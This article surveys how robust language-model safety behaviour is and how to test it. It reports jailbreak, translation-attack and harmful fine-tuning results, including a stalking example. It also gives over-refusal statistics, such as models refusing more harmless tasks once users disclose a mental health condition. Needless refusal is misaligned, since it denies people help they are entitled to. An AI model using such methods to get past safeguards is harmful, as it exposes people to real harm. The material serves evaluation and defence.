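# How well the safety behaviour of language models holds across users, adversarial prompts and fine-tuning

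## What it means for safety behaviour to be robust

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to respond safely to requests where some answers could cause harm. This safety behaviour includes refusing, giving a safe answer, adding a warning and directing the person to help. It is robust if it still holds when conditions differ from those of a standard test. A different kind of user may be asking, someone may have written the prompt to defeat the safeguards, or someone may have changed the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output.

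Suppose a man asks an assistant how to track his former partner through her phone without her noticing. In a standard test, the model receives the request in plain English, with no information about the sender, and refuses. If the assistant remembers earlier chats in which the man talked about the break-up and his worry for her safety, it may treat the same request as concern and answer. He might also reword the request so that its purpose is harder to recognise. If the model then answers, the new prompt is a jailbreak. Finally, if a company fine-tunes a copy of the model on its own customer-service conversations, that copy may answer the original prompt even though nothing in the company's data concerned stalking.

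Experiments have produced each of these failures. In *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) put the same harmful queries to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, with and without harmless memories of a user's routines, hobbies and work. The model gave harmful answers to 14.5% of the queries without memories and to between 24.5% and 29.3% with them, depending on the memory software. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) wrapped harmful requests in known jailbreak texts. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, gave unsafe answers to 10.3% of these, compared with 2.6% of a larger set without the jailbreak texts, while Qwen3.5-27B stayed at or below 0.1% on both. To test fine-tuning, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, trained Llama-2-7b-Chat for one pass on Alpaca, a harmless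 collection of general instructions. The share of harmful test requests whose answers got the worst safety grade then rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. That model is long out of date, but the result shows that even brief training on harmless data can weaken safety behaviour.

### How developers produce safety behaviour

A language model starts as a base model, which has only learned to continue text. Developers then show it requests paired with good answers and adjust the weights to make those answers more probable, a step called supervised fine-tuning. For safety, they add harmful requests paired with refusals or other safe answers. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), citing earlier work by Bianchi and colleagues, reports that if these safety examples make up around 5% of the training examples, that is often enough for the model to respond safely to about 95% of toxic prompts.

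A model that refuses every request gets a perfect score on any safety test that doesn't measure over-refusal, which is the refusal of harmless requests. Over-refusal depends heavily on what the training data contains besides refusals. Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026), in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, trained five Arabic-capable models on refusals alone. Three were refusing more than 80% of harmless prompts by the tenth training step, and the other two by the thirtieth. When the researchers mixed helpful answers back in, the best versions refused about 90–93% of harmful prompts and 14–23% of harmless ones.

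Preference training usually comes next. The model learns from pairs of answers to the same request, one marked as better. A common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one while keeping the model close to its earlier version. In a safety pair the better answer is typically a refusal, and its wording matters. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares refusals written by people with refusals that the model itself produced under instruction. The human-written refusals were improbable text for that model, and training it to prefer them inflated its refusal rate and damaged other abilities, so the developers used the model's own refusals.

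Neuwinger and colleagues measured how each training stage affected the safety of Apertus-8B, an open Swiss model, using their own multilingual training data. On a multilingual set of harmful prompts, the rate of unsafe responses fell from 12.2% for the base model to 1.4% after supervised training and 0.1% after DPO. DPO's effect on over-refusal varied by test. It cut refusals of harmless prompts built to resemble harmful ones from 13.5% to 7.7%, but raised the over-refusal rate on OR-Bench, a general over-refusal test, from 15.0% to 23.7%. Some of that increase may be due to the benchmark itself, since the researchers' automated judge classified about a fifth of the OR-Bench prompts it examined as harmful enough to refuse.

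Developers can also leave the weights unchanged and add a guard model, a separate classifier that screens prompts or responses. Zbib and colleagues found that adding a guard did not always increase protection. Before the Arabic-centric model Fanar had any extra safety training, a guard raised its refusals of harmful prompts from 74.7% to 82.2% and cut its refusals of harmless ones from 28.8% to 5.4%. After safety training, the same guard lowered refusals of harmful prompts in the other four models. The guard did not officially support Arabic, so these results are weak evidence about guards in general, but they show that developers have to test the whole system and cannot just add up the scores of its parts.

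### Fine-tuning and LoRA

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data. Qi and colleagues write the original weights as θ and the change as Δθ. Given m training examples, each with a system prompt sᵢ (the operator's standing instructions), a user message uᵢ and a target answer aᵢ, fine-tuning looks for the Δθ that minimises

Σᵢ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ).

The fine-tuning objective makes the target answers as probable as possible. It does not reward the model for keeping its old refusals unless the examples include refusals. A later section discusses the separate question of why ordinary data so often erodes them.

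Changing every weight of a large model takes a lot of compute. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is the usual way to fine-tune with less. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, about 16.8 million numbers, LoRA keeps the matrix fixed and adds to it the product of two thin matrices, say 4,096 × 8 and 8 × 4,096. Training changes only the 65,536 numbers in the thin matrices, 0.4% of the original count.

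A small update can still do great damage to a model's safety behaviour. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) ran nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and change. It scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 by how compliant, specific and convincing they were. The mean score was 0.82 after deliberately harmful fine-tuning of all the weights, and 0.81 after harmful fine-tuning through LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights.

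### A rate that depends on three things

The quantity to measure is the unsafe-response rate, the share of harmful test requests to which the model gives a harmful answer. Since it depends on who asks, how the prompt is worded and which weights are running, it helps to write it as a function:

R(u, t, θ) = Pr[the answer to t(x) is harmful, given user condition u and weights θ],

where x is a request picked at random from the test set. The user condition u covers whatever the system has about the person, such as age, health, finances, language or past conversations. The transformation t is whatever someone has done to the prompt to get past the safeguards, and t₀ means nothing at all. With u₀ for a user about whom the system knows nothing and θ₀ for the original weights, the standard test measures R(u₀, t₀, θ₀). The safety gap is the difference R(u, t, θ) − R(u₀, t₀, θ₀) on the same underlying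 requests. For GPT-4o with stored memories, it was between 10 and 15 percentage points.

Language can fall under either u or t, because translating a prompt changes its text. It belongs under u when people write in the language they speak, and under t when someone translates a request only to escape a refusal. The system prompt and any guard model belong to neither. The tester has to keep them the same across a comparison and report them, because they can change the result. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic reported that safety instructions in the system prompt of its chat service improved the behaviour of its model Claude Mythos 5.1.

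R counts harmful answers, which is not the same as counting missing refusals. When Zbib and colleagues had people read a sample of responses, 44 responses to harmful prompts contained no effective refusal. Of these, 25 were harmful, 9 mixed a refusal with leaked content, 6 were confused or irrelevant, and 4 steered the person somewhere safe. A tester who took every non-refusal for a harmful answer would have overstated the harm considerably. (How to choose the judge that makes these decisions, and how many prompts a test needs, comes in the next section.)

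Robustness means that R stays low as u, t and θ change, and that over-refusal stays low too. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) describes models carrying out tasks for a user with no profile, with a short biography, and with a biography that disclosed a mental health condition. For most models, personal context led to more refusals of harmful tasks, contrary to what Guo and colleagues found with stored memories. But refusals of harmless tasks also rose, and for Claude Opus 4.5 they went from 27.8% without a profile to 38.1% with the biography and 46.0% with the disclosure. A test that included only harmful tasks would record this as an improvement, even though people who disclosed a condition would be getting a worse assistant.

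Some developers now report both how safely a model responds to harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones. In its July 2026 report on Claude Opus 5, Anthropic claims high rates of harmless responses to single harmful requests, with over-refusal among the lowest of any recent model. This is Anthropic's own account, and its single-request results describe the baseline condition.

### Average, worst group and worst case

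"R stays low" can mean at least three things. Under the weakest standard, R is low on average across the people who use the system. Under a stricter one, R is low for every group of users, so the group with the highest R determines the result. Under the strictest, R stays low even when an attacker searches for failures by trying different t and, with access to the weights, different Δθ.

The invented numbers below show how far apart these can be. Suppose that the developer will accept an unsafe-response rate of up to 2%.

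| User group | Share of harmful requests | R, plain prompts | R, strongest jailbreak found |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, no stored history | 90% | 0.5% | 35% |
| English, stored history | 8% | 4% | 48% |
| Low-resource language | 2% | 20% | 70% |

The average over plain prompts is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.08 × 4 + 0.02 × 20, or about 1.2%, so the model passes by that standard. It fails the worst-group standard at 20% and the worst-case standard at 70%. The average also depends on how the groups are weighted, and would be 8.2% if all three counted equally. The smallest group makes one request in fifty but receives about a third of the harmful answers to plain prompts.

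In real models too, an average can hide large differences in safety. Neuwinger and colleagues tested Apertus-8B on harmful prompts translated into 59 languages other than English. The mean rate of unsafe responses was about 10%, but the rate was 4.8% in French and 31.8% in Amharic. Brito, Rios and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Not Universal*, ran jailbreak prompts for hate speech on 14 models and found that the rate of safe responses varied by up to 42% within a single model, depending on which minority the prompt attacked.

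Unlike the other two, the worst case can't be measured directly. A prompt can be reworded in endless ways, so a finite search gives only a lower bound, and a low attack success rate may just mean that the search was weak. Repeated attempts also raise the attacker's chance of success. If each attempt at a request works with probability p, and attempts are independent (a simplification), then at least one of k attempts works with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, which is 63% for p = 1% and k = 100. An attack success rate therefore means very little unless the tester reports how many attempts the attacker had.

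A defence can also improve average safety without improving the worst case. Hossain and colleagues tested a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that had been hardened against tampering. After fine-tuning on harmless data, its mean harmfulness score was 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the ordinary version. Under the most damaging attack, the scores were 0.87 and 0.88. The hardening might be useful to someone who only plans to adapt the model to office work, but it offered almost no protection against a determined attacker.

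### Who controls each change

Differences between users, such as being a teenager, speaking Yoruba or being in debt, are ordinary variation that nobody has to intend. Users control what they reveal, but the developer decides what the system stores and retrieves, and that choice affects how often the model gives harmful answers. Guo and colleagues compared five memory systems on five models. Mem0, which keeps more abstract memories, had the smallest increase in harmful answers on four of the five models. The worst-group standard seems to me the natural minimum for this kind of variation, because a developer judged by an average can neglect small groups.

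Adversarial prompts are deliberate attempts to make a model behave unsafely. The attacker controls the wording and the number of attempts, and can change both after seeing how the system responds. The developer controls the model, the guard that screens for unsafe content, and the limits on use. The failure rate among ordinary users is a poor guide to how well the system withstands attack, because attackers search for the rare prompts that work.

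Fine-tuning changes the model itself, and who controls the process depends on who has the weights. With a hosted model, the customer typically uploads data and the provider runs the training, so the provider can inspect the data, add safety examples and test the result. With an open-weight model, anyone who downloads the weights can run the training themselves, and the developer can rely only on protections built in before release.

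Fine-tuning can weaken safety by accident or by design. Hossain and colleagues call tampering accidental when a developer wants better performance on a harmless task and erodes the safeguards as a side effect, and malicious when harmful behaviour is the aim. In Qi and colleagues' experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuning on the harmless Alpaca dataset raised the share of answers graded most harmful from 5.5% to 31.8%, while fine-tuning on ten harmful examples raised it from 1.8% to 88.8%.

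Harmful fine-tuning can't always be classed as malicious or accidental. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes an experiment in which Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code and found that it then misbehaved on many unrelated questions. Someone could assemble such data out of malice or carelessness, and the resulting weights would be the same. Intent matters to a tester mainly beforehand, when deciding what to look for. A company worried about accidents can test the copy it means to deploy, while a developer about to release weights has to consider every copy that anyone might make.

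## Setting up a test that can detect a loss of safety

The safety gap is a difference between two measured rates, so an error in either one can create a gap that doesn't exist or hide one that does. A tester can avoid most of these errors by working in this order:

1. Write down what counts as a harmful answer.
2. Choose harmful requests that cover the harms of concern.
3. Pair each harmful request with a harmless one that resembles it.
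4. Run all the requests under the baseline condition.
5. Change one condition (the user context, the wording of the prompts or the weights) and run the same requests again.
6. Score both runs with the same judge.
7. Report the safety gap together with the change in over-refusal.

Only one thing should change in step 5. If a company fine-tunes a model and drops its system prompt at the same time, a rise in harmful answers could come from either change.

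### Defining harm and choosing requests

Researchers disagree about whether an answer is harmful when a model agrees to write malware but the program doesn't run. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test that gives a low score to answers that would be of little use to an attacker. The people who labelled responses for *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of automated judges, could still mark the broken malware as harmful, because they rated whether the model was complying. Usefulness better indicates the damage a model could do today, while compliance shows whether its safeguards held. The tester has to choose between these measures before seeing any results, and also decide how to score partial answers, answers with warnings and answers written as fiction.

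The requests should differ from one another. Souly and colleagues found that 24 of the 520 requests in AdvBench, a popular test set, ask for bomb-making instructions. A model that handles this topic badly will probably fail most of the 24, so they add little more information than one would. The Souly team's own set has 313 distinct requests in six categories of harm. Leading models refused all of them when asked plainly. A person with internet access could write a good answer to any of them within an hour, so the responses are easy to check.

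### Measuring over-refusal

The harmless requests from step 3 show whether a model refuses too much. For *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 harmless questions that share words or topics with harmful ones, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program). The questions come in ten types, including figures of speech, violence in video games, definitions and historical events. The researchers then edited the harmless questions as little as possible to make 200 harmful counterparts, for example by replacing the Python process with a person. A model that reacts only to the word "kill" will treat both questions the same way and get one of them wrong.

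A system prompt can strongly affect how often a model refuses harmless questions. XSTest separates full refusals from partial ones, where the model declines and then answers anyway. With its original system prompt, Llama-2-70b-chat, a now obsolete model, fully refused 38% of the harmless questions and partly refused another 21.6%. Without the system prompt, it fully refused 14% and partly refused 15.6%.

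A model that refuses more prompts doesn't necessarily give fewer harmful answers, so a tester has to measure both rates. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, did this for 21 open-weight models and found almost no correlation between the two (r = −0.03). On OR-Bench, Airavata-7B refused 40.7% of harmless prompts and still gave unsafe answers to 11.7% of harmful ones. The figures for Qwen-2.5-7B were 0.8% and 0.2%.

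### Why both runs need the same requests

If the two runs use different requests, the second set may simply be harder to handle safely, and the tester can't separate that from the effect of the change. Using the same requests removes this problem. It also makes the test more sensitive, because the tester can ignore every prompt whose verdict stayed the same. Let b be the number of prompts that had a safe answer at baseline and a harmful one after the change, and c the number that went the other way. For n prompts,

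safety gap = (b − c) / n.

If the change had no effect, each switch would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. McNemar's test, the standard method for paired yes-or-no results, calculates how often chance alone would give a split as uneven as the one observed. Here is an invented result for 300 requests:

| | Harmful after the change | Safe after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful at baseline | 7 | 2 |
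| Safe at baseline | 11 | 280 |

The unsafe-response rate doubled from 3% (9 of 300) to 6% (18 of 300). Thirteen verdicts changed, 11 of them for the worse. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time, so the result passes the usual 5% threshold. If the tester ignored the pairing and compared 9 of 300 with 18 of 300 as separate samples, a difference this large would occur by chance about 8% of the time, and the result would not pass.

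Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends paired analysis whenever two models answer the same questions, and says it adds precision without requiring more data. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) also uses the same requests with and without the attack.

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, adds the check of running the unchanged model twice and comparing the runs. The gap should be close to zero. If it isn't, its size shows the tester how much apparent change is noise.

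### How many prompts the test needs

Suppose a tester wants to notice a rise from 3% to 6%. By convention, the test should raise a false alarm no more than 5% of the time when nothing has changed (the 5% level), and should detect a real rise of this size at least 80% of the time (80% power). If the two runs use separate samples, each one needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.03 × 0.97 + 0.06 × 0.94) / (0.06 − 0.03)² ≈ 745 prompts.

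The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The middle bracket measures how much yes-or-no verdicts vary by chance at the two rates being compared. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference between those rates, halving the difference roughly quadruples the sample needed to detect it.

A paired test, which runs each request under both conditions, can need far fewer requests. About 375 are enough if verdicts switch as often as in the table above. This reduction depends on the two runs agreeing on most requests, and it disappears if a request's result in one run doesn't help predict its result in the other.

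With 100 prompts per group, the tester would expect three harmful answers in one group and six in the other. The 95% confidence intervals are about 0.6% to 8.5% and 2.2% to 12.6%, so any rate between 2.2% and 8.5% is compatible with both results. An unpaired test of this size would detect the doubling from 3% to 6% less than 20% of the time. A test with no harmful answers also proves little, because a model with a true rate of 3% will give none in 100 prompts about 5% of the time.

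These calculations assume that prompts are independent, but translations or paraphrases of the same request are not. Miller describes a mathematics test with 250 problems, each in several languages, for 2,500 questions. The standard error (the typical error in the average score) was 1.9 times as large when he grouped the translations of each problem as when he treated all 2,500 questions as independent. Kaplan writes six paraphrases of most questions and counts each set of six as one unit.

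Comparing many groups can also make chance variation look like a real difference. Suppose that twenty groups of users all have a true unsafe-response rate of 3%, and the tester runs 100 prompts for each. The chance that at least one group shows a rate of 6% or more is about 81%, and the chance that at least one shows 7% or more is nearly 50%. A report that singled out the worst group would then describe a disparity that doesn't exist. Likewise, if a tester makes twenty independent comparisons at the 5% significance level and there are no real differences, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%.

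The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, so each of the twenty must be significant at the 0.25% level. Keeping 80% power for each then takes about 1,420 prompts per condition instead of 745. An approach that takes fewer prompts is to treat the result for the worst group as provisional and test that group again with new requests. Such corrections can change conclusions. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for analysing such tests, re-examined a public ranking of models and found that a third of the gaps between adjacent models were not statistically significant after correction.

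### Choosing a judge

Keyword matching, the judge that needs the least computation, counts a response as harmful if it contains no stock refusal phrase. This can greatly overstate how often an attack succeeds. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested translation into low-resource languages as an attack on three open models. Keyword matching gave a success rate of 96.0%, while a model judge that assessed the content gave 2.7%. The researchers also read the 50 final responses from one of the models, Vicuna, and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English.

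Classifiers, which are models trained on labelled responses, assess content as well as refusal phrases. They take little compute to run and give reproducible results, but can fail on kinds of text that were rare in their training data. The classifier that Nguyen and colleagues used found no successes for an attack that hides requests in fiction, while the model judge found a success rate of 37.3%. For the translation attack, the classifier found a success rate of 62.7%, far higher than the model judge did. A tester therefore can't correct such a classifier's results by a fixed amount. The study had no human labels for individual responses, so it can't show which judge was right in each case.

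A rubric-based judge is a general language model that follows written scoring instructions. StrongREJECT is the best-known example. The model reads the request and the response, decides whether the response is a refusal, and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. After rescaling these ratings to run from 0 to 1, it calculates

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2,

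where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. An answer rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness gets (0.75 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.625. A refusal always gets 0, and so does a rambling answer with the lowest rating for both qualities. To turn scores into an unsafe-response rate, the tester needs a threshold, such as the 0.5 that Nguyen and colleagues used. In TamperBench, Hossain and colleagues averaged scores based on the same qualities instead.

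Souly and colleagues compared StrongREJECT with human ratings of 1,361 responses. On a 0-to-1 scale, its scores were off by 0.077 on average, with almost no bias in either direction, while keyword matching overrated responses by 0.48. They traced much of the exaggeration in older judges to jailbreaks that lower the quality of answers, which a judge that looks only for refusals misses. When they used jailbreaks on a model without safety training, which had few refusals to overcome, the ones best at defeating refusals in other models tended to make its answers worse. StrongREJECT measures usefulness to an attacker, so it can miss answers that would hurt the person asking. A later section covers judges that are given the user's circumstances, which address that case.

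Until recently, researchers mostly validated each judge on different data. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges on the same two sets of human-labelled responses. JailbreakQR has 400 responses from four models, including refusals. JailMeter-Eva has 330 responses from GPT-4o mini, with refusals removed, which makes the set harder to judge. Five of the judges used the same underlying language model, so differences between them came from their methods. The sixth, HarmBench, is a trained classifier.

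JADES, which splits each harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores the response on each, agreed with the human labels most often, on 92.3% of JailbreakQR and 95.2% of JailMeter-Eva. StrongREJECT came second, with 89.5% and 93.0%, and HarmBench third, with 88.3% on JailbreakQR. JailbreakBench, which uses a single overall verdict, did much worse. It agreed with the human labels on 85.5% of JailMeter-Eva, but a judge that labelled every response a failed jailbreak would score 78%, because people had labelled only 73 of the 330 responses as successful. Only 64.7% of the responses that JailbreakBench flagged as successful were successes according to the human labels.

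False alarms inflate the measured rate of unsafe responses. Of the six judges, JADES had the lowest false-alarm rates, wrongly flagging 5.8% of the failed attempts in JailbreakQR and 3.9% in JailMeter-Eva. Both datasets are entirely in English, and each was built by the developers of one of the judges, which could favour that judge. This probably doesn't explain JADES's lead, because it also did best on the dataset built by a rival's developers.

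*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports much worse results. Four widely used judges did little better than chance on average when checked against 6,642 human labels for responses to plain and adversarial prompts. On answers to plain harmful requests, for example, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for a larger Gemma model. These results probably differ from Mu's mainly because the audit labelled only responses that a StrongREJECT judge had already flagged, which left out most of the easy refusals. Its accuracy figures therefore describe disputed cases and don't measure how often judges miss harm. Combining judges didn't solve the problem, since they sometimes agreed almost unanimously on the wrong label.

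Human raters remain the reference, although they are slow and disagree with one another. Souly and colleagues spent $2,500 to have five people rate each of 1,361 responses. A tester can limit the cost by having people check a random sample of the responses that the judge flagged and another of those that it passed. Suppose the judge flags 40 of 1,000 responses and people confirm that 30 of them are harmful. If people also find 2 harmful answers in a random sample of 200 from the other 960, about 10 of the 960 are probably harmful, so the corrected estimate is 40 in 1,000. *A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects only for false alarms, but that alone moved one attack from the highest success rate to the lowest.

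### Does using the same judge cancel its errors?

Kaplan argues that a judge's stable biases cancel in a before-and-after comparison. This is roughly true for the gap, but not for the rates themselves. If a judge catches a share s of harmful answers and wrongly flags a share f of safe ones, then

measured gap = (s − f) × true gap.

With s = 90% and f = 6%, true rates of 3% and 6% would be measured as 8.5% and 11.0%. Both measured rates are far too high, but the gap between them, 2.5 points, is close to the true gap of 3 points.

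The calculation depends on s and f staying the same in both runs. Jailbreaks, new languages and fine-tuning can change the style of the answers, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judges' accuracy varied with both the attack and the model. If f rose from 6% to 9% while the model's true rate stayed at 3%, the test would show a loss of almost three points when there was none. The human checks therefore have to cover both runs.

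Switching judges between runs is even worse. Al Hasan and Biswas had two language models judge the same responses. The judges agreed closely on over-refusal (r = 0.99) but poorly on harmful answers (r = 0.36). For Llama-3.1-8B on one benchmark, one judge rated 0.11% of responses unsafe and the other 1.12%. A tester who switched from the first judge to the second could have reported a tenfold rise in unsafe responses from an unchanged model.

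### Repeated sampling and model settings

Language models usually pick each word with some randomness, controlled by a setting called temperature, so the same prompt can get a refusal the first time and a harmful answer the next. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat 100 times each, without any jailbreak. For half of the requests, their model judge flagged at least one of the 100 responses.

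The share of all responses that are harmful estimates the risk of a single attempt. The share of requests that get at least one harmful answer in k attempts estimates how often a persistent user could succeed, so the tester has to report k with it. This second measure also magnifies the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of safe responses, and its errors are independent, there is a 99% chance that it will flag at least one of 100 safe responses to the same request. In one experiment, keyword matching counted all 50 requests as successes.

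Sampling several responses to each request also reduces noise, but only up to a limit. In an example by Miller, two responses per question cut the variance of the average by a third and four cut it by half. No number could cut it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. New requests are therefore usually a better use of the budget. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier results. At temperature zero, a request that normally gets a harmful answer 30% of the time might get the same refusal every time, and the test would miss the harmful answers.

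Other settings can hide a change completely. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a model that can reason before answering, on medical advice with a growing share of subtly harmful examples. With reasoning on, its behaviour looked the same as after training on correct advice alone, even when three-quarters of the examples were harmful, but with reasoning off, it worsened steadily as the share grew. This is one small model, but operators often reduce reasoning to save money, so it makes sense to test with reasoning both on and off. The tester should also record the exact model version. Providers can update a hosted model without changing its name, so it makes sense to rerun the baseline alongside each new test.

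### Contaminated test sets and weak judges

Once a test set is public, its prompts can end up in training data, and a model may learn to refuse the published wording without becoming safer in general. This artificially lowers the baseline rate of unsafe responses. It could also exaggerate the safety gap, because reworded prompts would no longer match the examples the model had learned. To check for contamination, the tester can write new requests on the same topics. A much lower rate of unsafe responses to the published requests than to the new ones suggests contamination. Keeping part of the set private helps prevent it, which is partly why Maple and colleagues don't publish their attack prompts.

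A judge may also be less accurate in some languages than in others. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) cites a fact-checking study in which model judges had limited accuracy and often gave no verdict, especially in languages with less training data. Safety judges could have the same weakness. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 10% of requests in both English and Yoruba, and the judge catches 90% of the harmful answers in English but only 60% in Yoruba. With no false alarms, the test would report harmful answers to 9% of requests in English and 6% in Yoruba, so the model would appear safer in Yoruba. To compare languages, the tester needs fluent speakers to check a sample of responses in each one.

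## Testing and repairing safety across languages and cultures

Developers do most safety training in English. In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach tested whether the resulting safeguards held in low-resource languages, which have little text available for training. They translated harmful English prompts into these languages and gave them to GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. Translation raised the share of prompts that got past the safeguards from under 1% to 79%, according to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026). In high-resource languages the share stayed below 15%, according to *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies.

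Translation was a deliberate attack in that experiment, but people writing in their own language faced a similar problem. In the same year, Deng and colleagues built MultiJail, a set of harmful prompts in several languages, and found that even without any attempt to defeat the safeguards, prompts in low-resource languages were about three times as likely to produce harmful content as prompts in high-resource ones.

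### How far the gap has closed

These results no longer hold for some models. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) repeated the MultiJail test with 13 newer models, ten languages and 81,900 prompt-response pairs. It classed English, Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese as high-resource, and Bengali, Swahili and Javanese as low-resource. On average, the models gave unsafe answers to 22.2% of prompts in the high-resource languages and 24.5% in the low-resource ones.

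Three models account for the whole average gap, and the mean for the other ten is slightly below zero. The gap was 8.8 points for Mistral Large 3, 9.4 for EXAONE 3.5-7.8B (a small Korean model) and 17.4 for Llama 3.1-8B. GPT-5.2, o4-mini, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all had gaps within half a point of zero. Lee and colleagues report a gap of 2.8 points for Gemini 3 Pro, although they also write that every model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google was within one point of zero. DeepSeek, Llama 4, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 were slightly safer in the low-resource languages.

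Lee and colleagues report that the overall gap was not statistically significant (p = 0.24). This is hard to reconcile with the sample size, because a difference of 2.3 points across tens of thousands of responses would normally be clearly significant. The results for individual models are more useful, because they show that a developer can close the gap on translated prompts in these three languages and that some developers haven't. However, the average unsafe-response rate was above 20% even in high-resource languages, so the results don't show that the models are safe.

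### Separating language from national setting

MultiJail changes only the language of a prompt. A Korean version of a request about an American military base still concerns an American base, whereas someone in Seoul is more likely to ask about a Korean one. The main ROK-FORTRESS experiment varies the language and the national setting separately. It has 1,235 tasks on weapons, political violence, crime and leaks of sensitive information. Of these, 565 mention no particular country, so they need only an English and a Korean version. The other 670 have four versions, one for each combination of language (English or Korean) and setting (American or Korean). To change the setting, native Korean speakers replaced institutions, places and people with comparable ones and kept the harmful purpose the same.

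Each task also has a harmless counterpart and up to seven yes-or-no questions about what a response gives away. A panel of three model judges answers the questions. The risk score of a response is the weighted share of "yes" answers, with weights from 1 to 3 for severity, and a refusal scores 0. Averaged over tasks, the score S runs from 0 to 100. Lee and colleagues then calculate two differences:

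language drop = S(English) − S(Korean)

setting drop = ½ [S(English, US) − S(English, Korea) + S(Korean, US) − S(Korean, Korea)]

A positive drop means lower risk in the Korean version, so the sign is the reverse of the safety gap. In an invented example, a model scores 40 in English and 28 in Korean with the American setting, and 35 and 27 with the Korean setting. Changing the setting lowers the score by 5 points in English and 1 point in Korean, so the setting drop is the average, 3. The effect of language is 12 points in the American setting and 8 in the Korean one, so a tester who only translated the American prompts would overestimate the language effect for Korean users.

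Across 14 models, the language drop averaged about 10 points and the setting drop about 4. On tasks not set in a particular country, all models except Qwen 3 and Gemini 3 Pro had lower risk scores in Korean. Mistral Large 3 had the largest language drop, at 28 points. For two Korean models, K-EXAONE and Kanana 2, the effect of language was about 7 points smaller in the Korean setting than in the American one. Tests that only translated the prompts would have missed this difference. The other models showed no reliable difference of this kind.

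Much of this drop, which seems to reverse the findings of 2023, comes from how the researchers made the prompts. Experts had refined the wording against American models until the attacks worked. Translation keeps the request but can spoil the phrasing, pacing and cultural detail that made the attack effective. To check this, Lee and colleagues removed the jailbreak wording, leaving a plain request of one or two sentences, and measured how often models complied. The average drop shrank to 0.9 points. It was 4.5 points for the five closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but reversed to −6.0 for the five international open models, which complied more often in Korean than in English.

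The two experiments use different measures, a risk score and a compliance rate, so the sizes of the drops aren't strictly comparable, but this difference doesn't as easily explain the change of sign. For the open models, the low scores in Korean mainly reflected attacks that became less effective when translated. An attack developed in Korean from the start might work much better. A translated jailbreak therefore gives a poor estimate of the worst case in the new language.

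The models also refused more of the harmless counterparts in Korean, up to roughly twice as many. Extra refusals don't fully explain the result, though, because when Lee and colleagues compared only the responses that were not refusals, the Korean ones were still less harmful for 12 of the 14 models.

The experiment also shows that the choice of judge matters in a second language. Lee and colleagues compared panels of judges with human labels using F1, a score that penalises both missed harm and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect judge. The panel that did best on the original English prompts scored 0.88 on them but 0.75 on the Korean prompts with a Korean setting. They instead used a panel of one Korean, one American and one Chinese model, which scored between 0.78 and 0.86 on all four versions of the prompts.

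### Requests written for a local setting

Other researchers have found that adapting prompts to a culture makes models less safe. According to Lee and colleagues, culturally adapted prompts in the Korean benchmark CAGE had higher attack success rates than direct translations. In KSAFE-MM, which adds images, culturally grounded prompts also had higher attack success rates than generic ones. CAGE uses prompts generated by a language model across broad categories of harm, and KSAFE-MM includes new requests about sensitive topics in Korean history and society. ROK-FORTRESS instead replaces names and places in existing requests, so it can't reveal harms that exist only in Korea.

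Requests about local harms can also expose a safety gap in models that do well on translated tests. In Said and Sani (2025), *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, native Hausa speakers wrote versions of 60 requests about crimes familiar in Nigeria, such as local fraud schemes and home-made guns. The researchers put each request in four time frames, for 240 prompts per language. GPT-5.1 responded safely to 45.4% of the prompts in English and 30.8% in Hausa. For plain requests in the present tense, its safe response rate fell from 61.7% in English to 30.0% in Hausa. Gemini 3 Pro was about equally unsafe in both languages, with 25.4% safe responses in English and 27.9% in Hausa.

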